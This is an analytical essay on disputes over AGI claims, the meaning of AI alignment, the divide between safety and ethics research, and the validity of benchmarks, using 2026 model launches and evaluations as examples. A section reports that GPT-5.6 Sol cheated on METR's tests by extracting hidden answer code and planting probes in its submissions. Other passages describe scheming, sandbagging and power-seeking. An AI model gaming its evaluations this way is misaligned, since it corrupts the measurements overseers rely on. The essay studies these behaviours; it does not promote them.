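OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as saying at the news conference that people looking back in a couple of years might decide that AGI was created at about this time, and perhaps with this model. OpenAI did not formally make this claim in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

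Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, was less cautious and declared that AGI had arrived. Brockman shared Huang's post and wrote that the AGI era was beginning, and that people could date it from Astra, its predecessor or its successor. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports both statements. A claim that fits three models is hard to test, because it doesn't specify what a model would have to do to count as AGI.

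ARC Prize had some of the strongest evidence in Astra's favour. Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the *harness*, the software around a model during a test. With the higher-scoring harness, it used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in the number of moves needed. It still said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended. Its definition of AGI requires a system to be able to acquire any skill a human can, and the games test only some of those skills.

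Gary Marcus, the critic of deep learning who had debated Danny Lange in 2020, was impressed too. Astra had kept notes on the games in a symbolic shorthand, which Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, took as vindication of his long campaign for symbolic models of the world. But he said that nobody knew how robust the ability was, and he expected many failures on open-ended tasks. He complained that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition, and that "declaring victory without a definition simply muddies the waters". He offered his own ten-point definition and thought Astra met one or two of the points.

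| Question | What kind of question it is | What was known |
|---|---|---|
| Can Astra learn unfamiliar games in as few moves as people? | Factual | Yes, on nearly all levels of ARC-AGI-3, with one of the two harnesses |
| Does this ability carry over to open-ended tasks? | Factual | Unsettled; Marcus expected many failures |
| Does Astra outperform people at most economically valuable work? | Factual, once someone has decided which work counts and how to measure it | Unsettled |
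| Is it enough to outperform people at paid work, or must AGI also learn any new skill as efficiently as people do? | About the definition, and often about aims | No test of Astra can answer it |

The published figures don't show whether Astra outperforms people at work, which is the question OpenAI's definition raises. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. These scores would have to be compared with people's scores on the same tasks. OpenAI's GDPval test is based on work from many occupations, but OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

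The other definitions don't give a simple answer either. Nobody can calculate Astra's score on Legg and Hutter's formula. Morris and colleagues would compare Astra with skilled adults on a wide range of tasks and assign it a level. They had already put ChatGPT on the lowest level of AGI in 2023, so they would be less interested in whether Astra is AGI than in which level it has reached.

Marcus said Astra fell short "by conventional definitions", but the dispute is partly over which definitions are conventional. In 2022 he had proposed five tasks and said a single system would have to succeed at three or more of them. His objection to Huang is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's preferred definition, only on the principle that someone who announces that a goal has been reached should be able to say what the goal was.

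If Brockman and Marcus stopped using the word, they might agree on quite a lot. Marcus could accept that Astra does more work without supervision than earlier OpenAI models, and Brockman could accept that nobody has shown it to be as reliable and adaptable as a person across most tasks. They might still disagree about how well Astra will do outside closed games, which more tests could settle. They might also disagree about whether a system that did most paid work but learned new skills slowly would be what the field had been trying to build.

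## The dispute over what AI alignment should achieve

*Alignment* means making AI systems act as they should. Hardly anyone is against it, but the people who work on it disagree about which systems to align and what "should" means. "Alignment" is therefore a contested concept, like "AGI", and a change that makes a system more aligned in one sense might make it less aligned in another.

### Aligning what, and with what?

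Jha, Svarc and Bagiński point out in *Position* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) that alignment is a relation between two things, so anyone who wants to align AI has to say what they are aligning and with what. A typical definition, that AI systems should act in accordance with human values, leaves both questions open. "AI systems" could mean a chatbot, the chatbot together with the people who use it, or a machine that nobody has built yet. Jha and colleagues describe three ideals that answer these questions differently.

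The simplest meaning of alignment is *task reliability*. A system is aligned in this sense if it does what people want, as when a chatbot follows instructions or an image program describes a photograph accurately. This meaning became prominent with chatbots, most notably through OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a language model the company had trained further to follow instructions. OpenAI's researchers wrote that large language models can produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text, and that such models are not aligned with their users.

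*Social judiciousness* concerns the effects a system has in use. A system is misaligned if it creates, continues or worsens a harmful trend in society. The ideal comes from research on bias, inequality and misinformation. This research is not always called alignment, although some scholars began to discuss "thick alignment" in 2023. The harm can come from the training data, as when a face-recognition program is trained on too few dark-skinned faces, or from powerful people who use a well-made system for bad ends.

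*Takeover avoidance* concerns future systems that are smarter than people. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines might take control, and writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell developed the modern version of this worry in the 2000s and 2010s. The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared in this line of work, around 2016. These writers argue that a very capable system will work towards some goal, and that it is hard to write down a goal that includes everything people care about. Whatever its goal, the system can usually achieve more by gaining power and stopping people from switching it off, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. If its goal conflicts with what people want, it has a reason to hide this until nobody can interfere.

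| Ideal | What has to be aligned | With what | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure on a task | The developers' intentions | The system does the job badly |
| Social judiciousness | Systems in use, with the people around them | A moral or social standard from outside | The system harms society, even if it works as designed |
| Takeover avoidance | The goals of highly capable future systems | Goals that don't lead to a takeover | The system pursues a bad goal competently |

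Suppose a video site wants people to watch more videos, and its program doubles viewing time. The program is aligned by the standard of task reliability, but it fails by the standard of social judiciousness if it does so by keeping teenagers up until three in the morning. Someone who worries about AI takeovers may find the program uninteresting either way, because it can't make plans.

### How the ideals can conflict

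Jha and colleagues argue that the ideals compete, and their main example is hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. People who want reliable chatbots or worry about misinformation would like less of it, since they are dealing with harm from incompetence. People who fear an AI takeover, which would be harm from misdirected competence, may object to making models more accurate unless specific safeguards come with the change. The same improvement could give a model a better understanding of its own situation, which it might use to scheme against its supervisors or to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

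The weak point is the step from fewer hallucinations to better scheming, which Jha and colleagues have not measured. They propose that future experiments test how often methods that reduce hallucination also increase abilities useful for scheming, and whether better awareness of its situation makes a model more able to sandbag. Until someone answers these questions, the conflict is plausible but not established.

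They also distinguish *positive alignment*, which specifies what a system should do, from *negative alignment*, which specifies what it should not do. In logic the two can amount to the same thing. Write $W_a$ for "the developers want the system to do $a$" and $D_a$ for "the system does $a$". Then these formulas are equivalent:

$$\forall a\,(D_a \to W_a) \qquad\qquad \forall a\,(\neg W_a \to \neg D_a)$$

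The left one means that the developers want everything the system does, and the right one means that the system does nothing they don't want.

According to Jha and colleagues, the two differ in practice because developers check them on different sets of actions. Developers can fairly easily test whether a model can solve a list of maths problems, but nobody can list all the ways in which it might misbehave. A model can get better at maths and hallucinate more, as they say happened with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The two also differ for a simpler reason, which their formulas obscure. A chatbot that never answers does nothing wrong, but it is useless. "The system does what we want" more naturally means that it does everything the developers want, or $\forall a\,(W_a \to D_a)$, which is not equivalent to either formula.

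Task reliability mainly concerns positive alignment, and the other two ideals mainly negative alignment, so developers can succeed by one standard and fail by another. For example, they may train a model until its written reasoning contains nothing objectionable. Researchers at OpenAI warned in 2025 that this can cause a model to hide its intent. The developers would have the output they asked for, but a takeover would be harder to detect in advance.

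### Different aims or different forecasts?

Jha and colleagues consider the objection that people who disagree about alignment merely have different values. They reply that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who prefer another ideal must find a takeover implausible, which is a disagreement about facts. If so, much of the dispute over alignment is about forecasts, and evidence could settle it.

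The reply moves too fast, because people can expect the same things and still rank them differently. Suppose two researchers agree on some invented numbers. One research programme would lower the chance of a takeover that kills all 8 billion people by one in a million. Another would fix a medical program that will otherwise certainly kill 500 patients, all from a group it treats unfairly. The programme against takeovers saves more lives on average:

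$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 8{,}000$$

One researcher chooses it for that reason. The other agrees about the facts but would rather prevent 500 deaths that are sure to happen, or thinks it matters that the patients are victims of an injustice.

Statements about AI risk often mix a forecast with a ranking of harms. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, as saying that machines much smarter than people are "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". A critic might doubt that such machines will take over, or might accept Hinton's forecast but object that he treats harm to particular groups as minor because it doesn't threaten everyone.

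The hallucination example is also partly a question of fact and partly a disagreement about aims. If more accurate models are no better at scheming, the conflict disappears without anyone changing their aims. If more accurate models are better at scheming, both sides can accept that result and still disagree about whether the accuracy is worth the risk.

Jha and colleagues also claim that no single ideal could unite the three, because some changes help one and damage another. This doesn't follow. A heavier body can make a car safer but increase its fuel use, yet buyers can sensibly want a car that is both safe and economical. Someone could likewise coherently want an AI system that does its job, does society no harm and never tries to take over, even though they would have to make trade-offs.

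A milder objection is that the ideals rarely conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues grant that some projects serve several ideals, such as filtering harmful material out of training data or having outsiders test a model. They answer that the testers still have to decide what to look for, and could end up testing a model's ability to copy itself when the main worry was demographic bias. That is true, but this is a competition for time and money, which can arise even between people who share all their values and only expect different dangers.

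### AI ethics and AI safety

Two research communities correspond roughly to two of the ideals. AI ethics studies the harm that AI does to people now, such as discrimination or decisions that nobody can appeal. AI safety has concentrated on keeping increasingly capable systems under control. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe a criticism that each community faces. Critics of AI safety say that its concern with unlikely catastrophes takes money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Critics of AI ethics say that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague for an engineer to act on.

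To measure how far apart the communities are, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched them for keywords typical of each field and used a language model to check the matches. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 had only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. They then studied co-authorship rather than citations, because they consider citations a noisy sign of influence. Jha and colleagues nevertheless describe the work as a study of citations.

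They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same community. They also found that a chain of at most five collaborations linked 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels at random.

The separation looks real but less stark than the 83.1% figure suggests. The network included only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and 51% of them counted as mixed because their papers had keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also emphasize the few people who connect the communities. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 52.9% with random labels, so most of that concentration seems to be a feature of the whole network. People who never write papers together may also simply have divided up the work.

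Silva used language models to classify the content of 69,290 papers from ten conferences, again from 2020 to 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. The share of papers on safety grew from 0.5% to 6.4% and overtook the share on ethics, which stayed between 5% and 7%.

| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| include studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
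| mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

Only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva, drawing on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, argues that the usual definition of safety determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts only as bias.

Part of the contrast follows from how the categories were defined. Silva told the models to put papers on social bias in language models under ethics unless the papers treated bias mainly as a safety problem for advanced AI. Silva acknowledges this, and therefore also checked what vocabulary was used to describe racial harm in papers from every category. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in terms of safety.

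The study also casts some doubt on the idea that AI safety is about takeovers. Almost three quarters of the safety papers dealt with interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave. Twenty-eight papers, or 1.3%, dealt with scheming, dangerous abilities, biological risks or the control of uncooperative systems. Some researchers who study how models work internally may hope to prevent a takeover without saying so in their abstracts. Both studies also miss much of what AI companies publish themselves.

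### Unite the fields or label them?

Roytburg and Miller want to bring the communities together. They propose shared benchmarks, such as one that requires a model both to resist attempts to trick it into breaking its rules and to treat groups fairly. They also want joint conference sessions with mixed review panels, and research that combines methods, such as using safety researchers' tools for inspecting a model to audit it for bias.

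Jha and colleagues call this premature because a map of who works with whom can't show whether the ideals conflict. They want conferences to divide alignment into subfields, each with its own reviewers. Each paper would then be more likely to have a competent reviewer, but nobody might be responsible for noticing when an improvement in one subfield sets back another.

Their other recommendations are easier to accept. Researchers should say what they are aligning, what they are aligning it with, and which proxy they measure. Nobody can test a superintelligence yet, so researchers studying whether today's models have desirable preferences should call their subject "preference alignment". They should also be open about differences in method. Theories about how AI will affect society are also speculative, though usually less so than theories about AI takeovers.

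Jha and colleagues also warn against confusing a policy goal with a property of a model. Two researchers who both want to stop people from gradually losing influence to AI could still disagree about how a chatbot should behave. One might want chatbots to correct users' false beliefs, so that nobody ends up in a private fantasy world. The other might oppose this because it gives the chatbots' owners power over what people believe.

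Finally, they want researchers to explain these differences to policymakers. The European Union's AI Act mentions alignment with human intent but doesn't distinguish between the ideals, although a test for demographic bias has little in common with a test of whether a model can copy itself.

### What experts believe about the risk

Researchers disagree in their forecasts about AI. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a large machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) The answers formed two clusters. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always switch off a system that behaved badly.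 Others expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers' average agreement with the statement about switching systems off was 1.29, while academics' was 2.93. The survey included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded it, so their average is weak evidence about the field.

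Most (77%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. These people may accept that the problem exists but think it gets too much attention.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from real disagreement. About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, which would account for about 5% of the variation in answers, and people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field also gave each respondent one of four short passages to read, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news story, but none had a statistically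 significant effect on respondents' views. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that ignorance is the main cause.

Most of the statements in the survey were predictions, so it could hardly have revealed a disagreement about aims. The main question about preferences was when people should build AGI. Respondents who answered "never" were much less confident about the off switch (average 1.8) than those who answered "soon" (3.4). This fits the view that forecasts shape what people want, though what people want could also shape their forecasts.

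### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI will change the world gradually, as people learn to use it, and that it is a mistake to picture it as a humanlike intelligence. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes new methods, such as language models, from the products people build with them and from the slower process in which people adopt those products and adapt to them.

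In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They think the important property is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people can decide how much of it to give a machine. On this view, misalignment is one risk among several, along with accidents, arms races and misuse, and the main task is to make society resilient to failures of any kind. Someone who accepts this has less reason to spend a career studying the goals of a hypothetical machine.

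The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and then to become far more capable than people. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, describes the disagreement as "paradigmatic", though most of the reply is about facts.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety concerns slow down the use of AI where mistakes are costly. They mention a program for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. The AI Futures Project answers that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, regardless of what their hospitals were doing. Both can be right, because many people can take up a technology quickly but use it only a little. Narayanan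 and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for no more than 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with the AI Futures Project about how fast AI can learn from the real world. They note that self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely collect experience any faster. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so a machine that learned as efficiently would not need decades of data. The reply shows that learning this fast is physically possible, but not that anyone is about to build a machine that can do it.

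The argument over superintelligence may be partly about words. The AI Futures Project jokes that the same reasoning would prove that no machine is larger than a person, since "larger" could refer to height, weight or volume, even though a jumbo jet plainly is. But its forecasters are not sure how much this matters, because Narayanan and Kapoor eventually agree to discuss dangerously capable systems under another description.

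A later reply on the forum LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology* (2026), covers much of the same ground with newer evidence. Its author suspects that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't affect whether the essay is true.

### Looking for common ground

In July 2025 several of these people spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. Their joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), lists eleven points of agreement. They agree that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems should not control anything critical. They also want outside audits, and they think it would be dangerous for a company to let AI improve itself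 rapidly in secret.

The agreement depends partly on a definition. By "strong AGI" they mean systems that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Both sides expect AI to remain a fairly normal technology until such systems exist. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. Naming a result that would change their minds is a good sign that this part of the dispute is about forecasts.

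It may be a long time before events show which view is right. The forecasters behind *AI 2027* gave median dates for strong AGI between 2030 and 2035, and both sides expect many of the same developments before then. Both thought that AI systems might match the best people on ARC-AGI-3 by 2027 or 2028, so GPT-6 Astra's high scores in September 2026 don't favour either side, even though they came early. When the joint essay appeared in Asterisk, its authors were still working on measurements that could distinguish the two futures in advance.

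The two sides did not settle how much alignment ultimately matters. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is helpful but that other ways of controlling AI will also work. The *AI 2027* forecasters agree about weaker systems but expect those controls to fail once AI is far more capable than people, so they consider solving alignment essential. Experiments on today's models can't resolve this disagreement directly, and someone has to decide how much to spend on alignment before the answer is known.

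The joint essay also leaves out much of the wider dispute. Its authors differ mainly over how fast AI will advance, and none of their eleven points is about discrimination. A researcher who wants to stop banks from using an unfair lending program would find little in it to agree or disagree with.

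## Judging research when aims differ

AI researchers have to judge one another's work even when their aims differ. They submit papers to the same conferences and apply for the same jobs, so someone who fears an AI takeover may referee a paper on unfair lending.

### Bundy's three kinds of AI

In *What kind of field is AI?*, Bundy (1990) thought the field suffered from a "methodological malaise", partly because researchers did not agree on what kind of field it was. Other contributors to the same book had compared AI with physics, chemical engineering, thermodynamics and psychology. A researcher who sees AI as similar to physics will choose different projects from one who sees it as similar to chemical engineering, and will judge other people's work differently.

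Bundy divided AI by what motivates the people who do it. *Applied AI* uses existing techniques to build products for business, industry or the armed forces, and its main standard is whether the product sells and fills a need. *Cognitive science* uses AI techniques to model human or animal intelligence. Researchers test these models by experiment, and a good one shows all the behaviour that people or animals do and no other. *Basic AI* explores computational techniques that might be useful for simulating intelligent behaviour, whether or not anyone plans to use them in a product or a theory of the mind.

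He compared basic AI to the work of an engineer who tests ways of reinforcing concrete without building a particular bridge. Asking whether a technique is true makes no more sense than asking whether the internal combustion engine is true. But researchers can ask whether a claim about a technique is true, such as the claim that one technique is a special case of another.

People had thought less about how to judge basic AI than about the other two kinds, so Bundy proposed five criteria for it:

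- **Clarity:** a reader can understand the technique from a precise description, without studying the program.
- **Power:** the technique works on many problems, runs fast and needs little memory.
- **Parsimony:** if two techniques are otherwise equal, the simpler one deserves more credit.
- **Completeness:** the work is finished, so that a program runs and a notation can express what its designer meant it to express.
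- **Correctness:** the program behaves as it should, and any proofs about the technique are valid.

Bundy arrived at these criteria by collecting common complaints about AI research and reversing them. He had noticed that people often agree on what is wrong with a piece of work without agreeing on what would be right. One complaint was that a program written for a PhD would work on the example in the thesis and fail on everything else, which suggests that a good technique should work on many examples. The method seems sound, but it doesn't show how to weigh the criteria against each other when a powerful technique is also complicated.

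Another of his complaints shows why the kind of AI matters. A paper about a program for diagnosing bee diseases might explain at length why the diseases are important, then say about the program only that the author "built a rule based system". A referee from applied AI could still like the paper if beekeepers need the program, but one from basic AI would learn nothing she could use in another program.

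### When referees' preferences reverse

Bundy, who had been programme chairman of a major AI conference, recalled that referees disagreed about acceptance for more than half of the papers. Referees who were harsher than others on one kind of paper were more lenient on another, so he did not think some were simply stricter.

Suppose Anna and Ben referee the same papers and judge them by the same standard, so that each paper $p$ has a single quality score $q(p)$. Anna accepts papers that score at least $t_A$, and Ben accepts papers that score at least $t_B$. If Ben is stricter, he will reject some papers that Anna accepts, but she will never reject one that he accepts. Now suppose that Anna accepts paper 1 and Ben rejects it, while Ben accepts paper 2 and Anna rejects it. Then

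$$t_A \le q(1) < t_B \qquad\text{and}\qquad t_B \le q(2) < t_A.$$

Anna's threshold would have to be both lower and higher than Ben's, which is impossible. They must be using different standards, or at least one of them has misjudged a paper.

A single disagreement between referees proves little, because referees sometimes misjudge papers. But if Anna regularly prefers papers with theorems and Ben regularly prefers papers about working systems, different criteria explain the pattern better than mistakes, which would be scattered over all kinds of paper. Anna and Ben may still share an aim. Anna might reject a paper about a working system because she expects theorems to lead to better systems in the end, in which case they disagree about the solution.

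Bundy's evidence is one chairman's recollection. He did not name the conference, say how many papers it received or describe the kinds of paper on which opinions reversed. He also did not say how many referees each paper had, which affects how bad the disagreement looks. Two referees who decided by tossing coins would split on half of the papers, and three would split on three quarters. His account fits Cohen's finding that the papers at a large AI conference in 1990 fell into two quite separate groups, but it can't show how common such reversals were.

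### Construct validity

Benchmarks can't fully replace referees' judgment. Everyone can read the same score, but people still have to decide what it is evidence of. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for properties such as intelligence that, unlike height, can't be measured directly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading AI conferences, warns that a high score on a benchmark with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading.

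*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two classic checks to AI. *Convergent validity* means that different tests of the same ability give similar results, so models that do well on one benchmark of mathematical reasoning should also do well on others. *Discriminant validity* means that tests of different abilities can be told apart. If scores on a maths benchmark matched scores on a vocabulary test as closely as they matched other maths scores, the benchmark would probably be measuring something broader than maths.

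These checks help only after someone has decided which ability to measure. The number of sentences a translation program translates correctly can be a good measure of how useful the program is but a bad measure of how closely it resembles a human learner. The engineer and the psychologist could therefore disagree about whether the same benchmark is valid, and both could be right about their own research problem.

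### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, are a real example. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the benchmark, explains that each completed level is scored on the number of actions the model took, so the overall score is not the share of games won. If the human baseline is $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the level's score is $(h/a)^2$, up to a maximum of 115%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. A model could score roughly 63% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by playing efficiently but failing to finish some games.

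The two harnesses differ in what they let the model remember. With the Standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize tried both at several reasoning settings:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
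|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The difference in reasoning settings explains almost none of the gap between the two published headline figures. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored far higher with the Provider Adapter than it ever did with the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting.

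ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. It uses the Provider Adapter to find out how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it.

OpenAI had already argued that the minimal conditions were misleading. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two of its staff reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again. The harness also discarded the oldest moves once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. When the staff kept the reasoning and condensed the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. They recommended comparing models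 with the settings OpenAI uses in its own products.

ARC Prize answered that its official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to the technology news site The Decoder. It had earlier refused to allow any custom harnesses because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built the software around it. The Decoder reports a test that supports this concern, in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

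That result counts against a harness made for a particular game, but not against the Provider Adapter, which has no special knowledge of any game and produced high scores across the whole hidden set. The Standard harness is also not entirely neutral, because identical conditions put a model at a disadvantage if it was trained to rely on its earlier reasoning, as OpenAI says its models are. Whether that matters depends on what one wants to know. Someone choosing a model for an office should care more about the condition that resembles the product, while a researcher studying general intelligence has to decide whether a model's memory of its own reasoning is part of its intelligence or only a tool it uses.

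Some confusion about the scores had nothing to do with aims. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7%. It is hard to think of a research problem that would require giving one model a memory and not the other.

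### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Sol was also hard to score on a test of longer tasks. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, tried to measure Sol's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take a person two hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

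Sol often cheated, by which METR means that it exploited bugs in the test or used methods that the task did not allow. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests that its final answer would have to pass. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on what METR did with these attempts:

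| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for a customer who wants working software, because a program that passes its tests by stealing the answers may not do anything useful. But it may underestimate Sol's ability, since the model might have been able to finish some of those tasks honestly. Counting the cheating attempts as successes makes sense only if all that matters is passing the checks.

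Even the apparent compromise of leaving the attempts out assumes that the remaining tasks give a fair picture. Here they did not, because METR had no data for several long tasks that would have been the most informative. The choice of how to treat the attempts also affects how Sol compares with other models. At 11.3 hours it was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, but at 270 hours it would have been far ahead of both.

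METR warned that none of the three figures robustly measures what Sol can do. The highest is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The intervals around the two lower figures overlap, so part of the difference between them may be due to chance. It would therefore be wrong to treat whichever figure fits one's aim as reliable.

Better tests could settle part of this disagreement. METR could fix the bugs, rerun the tasks and see how many Sol completes honestly. It also suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, which it could check by changing the wording. But these experiments would not settle whether a cheating attempt should count against a model when a bug is there to exploit.

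To a researcher who studies misbehaviour, the cheating is itself a result. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported it, because worse tendencies would probably have come to light too. If later models misbehave much less, customers would probably be pleased, but METR may worry more, because the models might have learned to hide it. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

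### The scores that developers advertise

Most people see benchmark scores in companies' announcements of new models. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared in the announcement of only one model. Even the most frequently highlighted benchmark, a set of competition maths problems called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

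Developers described the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench was designed to test programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. xAI first called it a test of coding and later a test of "cost-efficient intelligence". These labels can't all describe the test equally well, and a reader who sees only the label may think that two companies have tested different abilities.

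GPQA Diamond, the second most popular benchmark, is now used for a different purpose from the one its creators intended. They wrote difficult questions in chemistry, physics and biology for experiments on how people could supervise an AI that knows more than they do. The experiments needed questions that experts could answer but other people could not easily look up online. Developers now advertise their models' high scores on the benchmark. A high score may well show that a model knows a lot of science, but alone it shows little about what people can check, which was the subject of the experiments.

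Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks flexibly, more to tell a story of progress than as standard measurements. The inconsistent labels support this. The 63.2% figure is weaker evidence, because the collection covers models that produce images, sound and video as well as text, and developers wouldn't test a video generator on programming problems. The collection also leaves out the more technical documents that companies publish with their models, where safety tests usually appear. So the finding that none of the 231 benchmarks dealt with bias or safety applies to what companies choose to advertise, not to everything they test.

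They also report that criticism seems to have little effect. In July 2025 a review estimated that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular benchmark, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the year's mentions of the benchmark came after the review. But July is the middle of the year, so roughly half of the mentions would have come later anyway. The figure shows only that developers did not abandon the test.

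### What a score can support

Statements about AI progress usually go well beyond the test behind them. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, argue that a score supports such a statement only together with further assumptions. If $M$ is the measurement, $A$ the assumptions and $I$ the conclusion someone wants to draw, the argument has the form

$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I.$$

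They describe five kinds of conclusion, with conditions that would justify each:

| Conclusion | What also has to be true |
|---|---|
| The model will do as well on new examples of the same kind | The test data are independent of the model, a random sample and numerous enough |
| It will do as well on related benchmarks | Results hold up when the data, the exact task or the scoring rule changes |
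| It is this good at the task in general | The benchmark's questions, data and scoring rule capture what matters about the task |
| No model could do much better | The models are varied, the dataset is large and it includes the relevant information |
| People should use the score to make a certain decision | The decision rule reflects what they value, is fair to different groups and has no harmful wider effects |

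Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this to ImageNet, the contest in which programs sorted photographs. When other researchers collected new photographs in the same way, models did about 11% to 14% worse on them, but their ranking stayed the same. The ranking also held on several other collections of images. So ImageNet scores are decent evidence of which model classifies images better, but poor evidence of how often either will be wrong on other images. A researcher who wants to know which of two designs is better can rely on them more than a hospital can if it needs to know how many mistakes to expect.

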